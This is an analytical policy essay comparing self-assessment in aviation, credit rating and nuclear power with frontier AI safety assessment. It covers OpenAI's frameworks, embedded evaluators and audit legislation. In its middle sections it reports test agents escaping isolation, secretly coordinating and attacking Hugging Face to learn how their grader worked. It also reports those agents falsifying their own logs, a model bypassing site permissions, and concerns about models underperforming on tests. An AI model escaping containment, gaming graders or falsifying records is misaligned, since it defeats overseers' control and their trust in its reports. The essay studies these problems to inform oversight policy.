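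According to *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, defenders of issuer-paid ratings argue that no single fee is worth losing investors' trust. Concern for its reputation evidently did not keep S&P from the 1974 increase, although it may have kept the increase small.

Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't guarantee neutral ratings, since an investor who already owns a bond may want a high rating for it. An experiment described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters could favor the position of the investor who paid them, though scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not by itself make them more accurate. An assessor with no reason to favor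 anyone may still have little reason to work hard, which is why the Gujarat trial also paid for accuracy.

### Bias in people who try to be fair

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman studied people who were trying to give an honest opinion, unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a pollution reading.

In their first experiment, 139 professional auditors each judged five accounting cases to which the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half to imagine that the company had hired them and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The client was imaginary, and no auditor stood to gain from approving its accounts. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting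 firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

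The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

These private estimates did not differ significantly between advisers who received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of pay. But the bias appeared even among advisers on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from it. In a third experiment, where everyone received a flat fee, private estimates were again biased toward the client.

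Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, unlike real auditors, did not risk punishment for fraud. That risk might make professionals more careful, but it can't make them correct a bias they underestimate.

Rewarding accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the laboratory. The rewards differed greatly in size, but the tasks were also very different. An auditor can stop inventing readings, whereas advisers who misjudge their own bias don't know how far to adjust. Reaching a safety finding is often more like the advisers' task. Boeing's engineers, for example, had to judge how quickly an ordinary pilot would respond to a failure. Paying such people from a neutral fund would remove one source of bias, but they might still favor a company they regarded as their client or employer.

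### Trying one assessor after another

A company can also get a misleading result from assessors who are honest and unbiased. Suppose an unsafe product has a 10% chance of passing any one assessment because the assessor misses the flaw. The chance that it fails five independent assessments is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A company that can hire five assessors and publish only the best result will get a pass for its unsafe product about 41% of the time.

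The public also learns less from each pass. Suppose that half of all products are unsafe, and that a single assessment passes 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. If every product gets exactly one assessment, 10% of those that pass are unsafe. If every company can try up to five assessors and hide the failures, nearly all the safe products and 41% of the unsafe ones pass, so about 29% of those that pass are unsafe.

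The effect is smaller if the assessors tend to miss the same flaws, as reviewers who read the same documents often do. It is larger if the company knows in advance which assessors are lenient. In the old Gujarat system, auditors could attract business by being known as lenient, and bond issuers can similarly shop around among rating agencies.

### When nobody can measure the right answer

The Gujarat reform relied on pollution having a true value that engineers could check. If an auditor reported too little pollution, an engineer could find out by measuring the same chimney a few days later, and the researchers could then lower the auditor's fee.

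A judgement about the risk of a rare catastrophe can't be checked in the same way. Suppose an assessor accepts a claim that a system will cause a crash once in 10 million flight hours, but the true figure is once in a million. If the fleet flies 300,000 hours in its first year, there is about a 74% chance of no crash, so a regulator that paid the assessor a bonus for a crash-free year would usually reward the mistake.

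Regulators can have other engineers repeat a sample of the work, but those engineers will miss an error if they share the wrong assumption that caused it.

Another option is to test assessors on a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly plant a fault in a practice version of a safety analysis and count how many assessors find it. This would expose careless assessors, but only test them on the kinds of fault that somebody had already thought of.

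Complicated products also make it harder to keep assessors independent of the companies they assess. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year where it takes time to learn the client's business, as it surely does with an airliner manufacturer. But the longer an assessor works beside a company's engineers, the more likely they are to see problems from the company's point of view.

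A rule against hiding failed assessments is easier to transfer to AI developers, because a regulator can enforce it without knowing the true level of risk. The regulator only needs to know which assessors the developer hired and what each concluded.

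## How AI developers assess their own models, and what outsiders have found

The FAA wrote the rules that the 737 MAX had to meet and could overrule any finding it had delegated to Boeing. A frontier AI developer writes its own safety standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

Developers usually call this standard a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes what the frameworks have in common. Companies say when they will test their models and promise not to underestimate what the models can do. They also commit to halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. The details vary, and each company can revise its own framework.

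### One release at OpenAI

OpenAI's model Astra, which the company was preparing for release in September 2026, went through such a process. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities against two thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. It will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

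OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. It had never given a model that rating before. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the evaluations and applied the stricter rules to itself. In aviation terms, it wrote the certification basis, showed compliance and made the finding of compliance.

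OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on whether a model has crossed a threshold and one on the safeguards and how well they work. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation without the agreement of anyone outside OpenAI, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

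After a serious security incident in July, OpenAI tightened these procedures. It described them that November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next:

- During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. The company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend.
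- Employees then use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on its safeguards, and publishes the results in a "system card". Outsiders also test the most capable models.

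OpenAI wants to add safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas Boeing's engineers could at least start from a list of ways known parts might fail.

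A company can update its own standard quickly and without anyone's permission, but this also leaves it free to loosen the standard. OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The FAA, by contrast, had not finished updating its rule on changed aircraft more than seven years after the first MAX crash.

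### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must disclose how much they used outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and does not require outside assessors either.

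The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice also generally asks for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on how its practices fit the California and EU rules. The framework applies to released models. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, for the risk that they will get around oversight. The July incident mainly involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

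### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 set no dates, but in December the six companies agreed on some, which Stan lists. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

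Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the companies' pledges as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies choose and hire the auditors. The dated commitments do not specify what an auditor must examine, whether models used only inside the company count, or who will see the results, and they set no deadline for finishing an audit. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty under them.

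In one respect the accord asks for less than Gujarat's old audit system, which at least required a yearly report to the regulator.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that do long tasks on their own) with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some agents escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

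The harm therefore came from a safety test. Test flights can also kill people, but a manufacturer normally knows which of its aircraft are flying. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

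OpenAI had some signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. 日本時事新聞 reported that an internal service the agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and that the company began to treat this as a security incident the next day. Researchers later told outside investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI recognised the danger at the time.

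California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over documents that invited assessors have no power to demand, much as Japan's parliamentary inquiry obtained papers that the nuclear regulator had withheld.

### What METR's investigation established

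OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at the company. Two of the researchers came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks because of a fault in the test. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, although The Decoder had earlier reported that the goal was to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

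The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This complicates any assessment that relies on a model's own logs. Boeing's assessment of MCAS did not have this problem because the aircraft could not alter the documents, although they were incomplete.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would need to know these four things to decide whether OpenAI could safely continue.

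OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because they complained about gaps, it supplied a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

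METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also depended on the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, but they may have underestimated it, as the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments underestimated their own bias.

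OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### When OpenAI acted on its own findings

The best evidence for self-assessment is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without an order from any regulator. Reuters reported that the company shelved the model in September 2026, when it was planned for release the following month, because it fell short in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

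OpenAI announced in August that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

On 20 September an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

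This response was much faster than the one in July, but a single agent contacting a chatbot is a much simpler event than hundreds of agents cooperating in secret.

OpenAI has also published some embarrassing findings, including that a model in training had bypassed the permissions on a government statistics site to obtain data. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication. Boeing's engineers had no comparable way to make their doubts about MCAS public. But if people at OpenAI disagree about publishing an incident, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders.

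These decisions show that a developer can act against its short-term commercial interest. But they all came within about three months of an attack that had embarrassed the company and drawn public attention, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do under less public scrutiny. Outsiders also can't see the cases in which OpenAI's tests missed a problem or its leaders overruled a warning. Outsiders would learn more if an independent group retested a sample of the models that OpenAI had passed.

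### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

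On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced a first phase with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of those terms.

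| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
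| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce receives no fee, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. The complete findings will go to the board's safety committee, but if Transluce finds that an internal model is dangerous, the public will not learn the results from its report.

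Goodfire's position looks less independent. Mowshowitz thought its role resembled contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

Critics were most concerned about access to people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment.

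Boeing's unit members faced similar limits on contact with the FAA. An employee who knows about an ignored warning may not want to reveal it through a channel the employer controls.

By early December Apollo was in open dispute with OpenAI. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo could complain publicly because it had secured the right to describe the conditions of its work.

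### How often outsiders contradict a developer

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often outside assessors have contradicted a developer's safety judgement. The Hugging Face investigation could add little to such a count, because the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

Outsiders have more clearly added to what developers know. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions. This is unwelcome for a company that judges its models partly by graded tests. But the finding came from a collaboration, so it doesn't show what happens when an assessor and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

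If outside assessors contradict developers in only a few cases, that could mean that developers judge their models well, that assessors see too little, or that assessors hesitate to offend a company whose permission they need. Records of what assessors asked to see would help distinguish between these explanations. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

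## Which lessons carry over to AI

People who want outsiders to assess AI models often cite the 737 MAX as a warning against letting companies check themselves. The AEC comes up much less often, although the American and British governments each test AI models while also promoting the industry that builds them.

### What people take from the 737 MAX

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts use confidential information to check whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices adequate. They argue that the public can't judge this from what companies publish, because some details have to stay secret and the companies profit from a favourable assessment. They conclude from the MAX that auditors "must be genuinely independent third parties". They also warn that a regulator without technical expertise becomes a rubber stamp.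 They would leave the auditing to private organisations under public oversight, because governments struggle to match private salaries.

Two of their figures need correcting, though the corrected figures are still high enough to worry about. They write that Boeing certified 96% of the MAX's parts itself. This probably comes from an FAA official's statement that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work, according to Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis*. That figure covers the whole company, a year after the FAA had approved the MAX. A better figure for the MAX itself is the 87% of certification plans that Boeing held by November 2016. They also write that 39% of Boeing's representatives perceived undue pressure, but this leaves out the word "potential" and counts only those who replied to the survey.

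Independence alone would not have exposed MCAS. The European regulator was independent of Boeing in 2017 and still accepted the aircraft, because nobody had told its engineers that MCAS was important. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by asking that auditors have access to training records, the model's internals and the company's staff. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if audits became compulsory.

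*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws a different lesson from the MAX, Three Mile Island and the space shuttle Challenger. "Normalization of deviance" means people come to accept a breach of a safety norm because nothing bad has happened yet. Engineers had seen seals on the shuttle's rockets erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are making the same mistake when they treat each release without a disaster as proof that their tests work.

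On this view, a company can cause a catastrophe even if nobody is dishonest and it follows every procedure. The MAX case supports this view. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the rules, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Barkett and colleagues go too far when they write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks". Some engineers questioned parts of the design, but the chief engineer who approved MCAS did not know that it relied on one sensor. Barkett and colleagues also chose three disasters to study, and they acknowledge that these cases can't show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

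### The case for internal assessment, and for waiting

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says that outside assessments "complement and support" a company's own. Its members first test what a model can do and then whether their safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can confirm the results, use independent methods or supply expertise that the company lacks. The aviation industry defends delegation in much the same way, and the argument has some merit, because people inside Boeing did notice a danger in MCAS. But the Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to seek it.

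According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called assessors embedded in AI companies key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, and committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for its rivals.

Others think it is too early to make audits compulsory. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", which policymakers would have to put in place before the audits could work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it is notoriously hard to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know.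 According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

A bad audit could be worse than none if customers and courts treat it as proof of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

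The lack of fixed standards for AI models is a good argument against issuing pass-or-fail certificates now, but a weaker one against letting outsiders examine the models. The AEC reviewed reactors one at a time before fixed standards existed, and its outside experts still identified the gaps in the evidence for the Fermi reactor's safety.

### How AI differs from aviation

AI has no equivalent of the FAA's list of rules for an aircraft, and the Center for Democracy and Technology sees little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the vaguest framework will be the easiest to satisfy. This weakens the case for certificates and gives more reason to have outsiders judge the framework itself.

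Boeing's engineers could also start from known failure rates for sensors and other parts. AI developers have no such data for dangerous behaviour, and testing is a slow way to get it. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure. The true rate could still be three in 10,000, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing every test (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a model handling a million similar tasks a day would fail dangerously about 300 times a day. Outsiders would need as many tests as the developer to establish a low failure rate, so they will often learn more by examining the safeguards and the model's behaviour in real use than by running more tests.

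Expertise is a problem in both industries, but it seems worse in AI. Private companies control much of the data and computing power an auditor would need, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, and Barkett and colleagues argue that the gap widens every year. Still, outsiders can be useful without matching a developer's whole staff. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report.

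AI developers also release products much faster. The FAA approved the MAX about five years after Boeing applied, whereas OpenAI planned to release one model in September 2026 and another the following month. Outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks and often have only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. At that pace, a full review before every release would either be rushed or cause long delays. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so assessors also need to be present long before release.

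Unlike an aircraft, a capable model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Brundage and colleagues expect such underperformance to become more likely. An outsider who can only send the model questions is easier to fool than an employee who sees how it behaves in ordinary work. This is a reason to give assessors the records of training and internal use rather than rely on outside tests of the finished product.

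Finally, the FAA grounded the MAX and took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. No American regulator has equivalent powers over AI developers, so a company could release a model despite a damning audit. Outside assessment of AI will probably achieve less than the Gujarat audits did until somebody can act on the results. Self-assessment is also riskier without a regulator, since the FAA could at least overrule the Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf.

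### A late change to MCAS and to a model

The history of MCAS suggests how an AI assessment could fail even if everyone involved is competent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer calls a model dangerous if it completes at least 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. In March the model completes 18%, and an outside assessor gets the same result. In April engineers give it new tools and more time for each task, to make it a better coding assistant. It could now complete 36% of the hacking tasks, but nobody repeats the test, because the change was meant to help with coding.

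| Stage | MCAS | The imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Acted in tightening turns at high speed | Completes 18% of the hacking tasks |
| Assessment | Boeing rates a false activation as less serious than a runaway stabiliser | Developer and outsider rate it below the threshold |
| Late change | Boeing extends it to low speeds and makes it much stronger (March 2016) | Engineers add tools and working time (April) |
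| Missing step | Boeing does not update the certification documents or repeat several tests | Nobody repeats the hacking tasks |
| Approval | FAA certifies the MAX (March 2017) | Developer releases the model with its March rating (May) |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had run several tests before redesigning MCAS but had not repeated them afterward.

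In the AI example, the outside assessor was independent and its March rating was correct. The mistake was applying that rating to a different product. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They note that developers already change models during outside evaluations, sometimes without telling the evaluators, which can invalidate the results.

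Somebody would still have to decide which changes require a full review, because reviewing every small update would never end. If the developer decides, it could make Boeing's mistake. One compromise is to rerun a short automated test after any change to a model's training, tools or working time, and to repeat the full assessment if the score rises by more than, say, five percentage points. In the example, the short test would show the score doubling. Rerunning it would cost far less than repeating a test flight, so an AI developer would have less excuse than Boeing for not retesting.

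### What each design would fix

The main proposals for outside assessment address different weaknesses, and not all of them would catch the late change in the example.

| Design | Weakness it addresses | Would it catch the late change? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body | Companies that cut corners or keep warnings to themselves | Only if its standards require a retest |
| Clearinghouse that assigns and pays assessors | Developers who pick lenient assessors | Not if the assessor comes only once |
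| Assessors embedded in the company | Incomplete information | Probably, if they can see every change |
| State approval before release | Nobody outside the company can refuse a release | Yes, if the approval covers only the version tested |
| Review by several governments | One reviewer's blind spots | Only if one of them tests the final version |

An industry body could resemble the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American utilities inspect one another's plants. AI developers share one of the utilities' motives, because a disaster at one company can damage them all. After a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, distrust of Chinese milk products lasted for at least a decade, according to Brundage and colleagues. But most utilities served separate regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want rivals inspecting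 their systems. The nuclear institute also had the support of an insurer that could charge badly run plants more. Some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI, so an AI body might lack that support.

A clearinghouse, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the assessors, as in the Gujarat trial with pollution auditors. Financial auditing shows why this matters. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor had a lot to lose by displeasing its client. A common fund might also give assessors a steadier income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that the current arrangements are unsustainable. But only a few organisations can assess frontier models, and assigning them at random won't help much if they all still depend on the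 developer's goodwill for access.

Embedded assessors address the problem of access more directly. Charnock and colleagues would give them the same access as employees who do similar work, keep them in the company continuously and have them publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but the assessors would state whether the removals mattered to their conclusions. With similar access, FAA engineers could have seen the whole of MCAS instead of fragments. Government inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat plants, but they have legal powers, whereas AI assessors depend on an invitation. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's board and eventually to a government body. Involving a government body would help only if it could act on those concerns.

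State approval would supply that power. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its plan on the FAA's type certificate. A developer would need permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set the conditions of release.

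*Certified Safe* defends the FAA's process by citing a total of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, another figure that leaves out the MAX crashes. The plan would also leave the developer in control of most of the evidence, as Boeing was. *Certified Safe* acknowledges two large gaps: nobody has yet written a complete list of requirements or devised reliable experiments to test them.

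Review by several governments would help if each did its own checking, as Brazil's regulator did when it called for training on MCAS. American and British government testers have examined some of the same AI models before release. If the testers work from the same briefings and use similar test questions, they are likely to miss the same flaws.

### Laws and bills on AI assessment

Several American laws and bills would require audits of AI developers, but they differ on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, Charnock and colleagues note. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would require developers to hire an auditor to check whether they follow their own security protocols, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. In both states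 the company would choose its auditor, and in Michigan it would also write the standard it is audited against.

California's SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme in which companies could seek certification from an "independent verification organization" in exchange for some protection from liability (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). That version stalled in 2025, and its backers planned to change the type of legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* summarises a text that would require a state agency to act by January 2028 on selecting and regulating the organisations. State oversight should guard against lenient certifiers better than letting developers choose freely. But if certification still brings protection from liability, people harmed by a wrongly certified model could find it harder to get compensation.

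In June 2026 the bill's sponsor agreed to coordinate it with AB 1405, another California bill on AI assessment (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). The Assure Act, a newer California proposal, comes closest to the embedded design. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to cover model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). In *Chapter 426*, Virginia's General Assembly took a more cautious approach and ordered a study of independent verification organisations, including whether the state could license them.

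The Great American AI Act of June 2026 would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. The MAX gives a reason to worry about the freeze. Foreign regulators were able to ground the aircraft before the FAA did because they didn't need its agreement. Under the freeze, states would have less power to act on their own if federal auditors missed a danger.

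Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), proposes third-party safety reviews (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A top OpenAI executive has endorsed that plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. So at least one large developer no longer objects to compulsory outside review in principle, though much will depend on who picks the reviewers.

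### Governments that both test AI and promote it

The American government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants the country's AI industry to grow. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency was likewise part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

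According to Brundage and colleagues, both institutes have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that a tester inside a department that promotes the industry can do useful work. It doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened to stop a release that the department wanted. The AEC's commissioners faced that kind of conflict over the Fermi reactor and granted the construction permit.

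The comparison with the AEC is limited because the AEC could refuse a licence, while neither institute licenses AI models. The institutes' immediate weakness is that they need developers' cooperation to see a model before release. A tester that could lose its access has a reason to be lenient, even if it has no mandate to promote the industry.

The AEC's history becomes more relevant if a government gives its testers the power to block a release. The same officials might then be responsible for both the industry's growth and decisions that slow it. Splitting the AEC took nearly two decades from the first serious suggestion, and by then the agency had a large industry to protect. It would probably be easier to separate the two jobs before giving testers the power to block releases. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests giving the evaluations to institutions with a record of serving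 the public interest, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil rights group.

There is also an argument for keeping promotion and regulation in one agency, similar to the one Congress heard about the AEC in the 1950s. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so a separate regulator might struggle to recruit them. Developers may also share more with an agency they expect to help them.

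If the testers stay where they are, control of their budget will matter a great deal, as it did when the AEC diverted safety research funds to its breeder reactor. An AI institute with its own budget for staff and computing power, and the right to publish without its department's approval, would be better protected than one with only a promise of independence.
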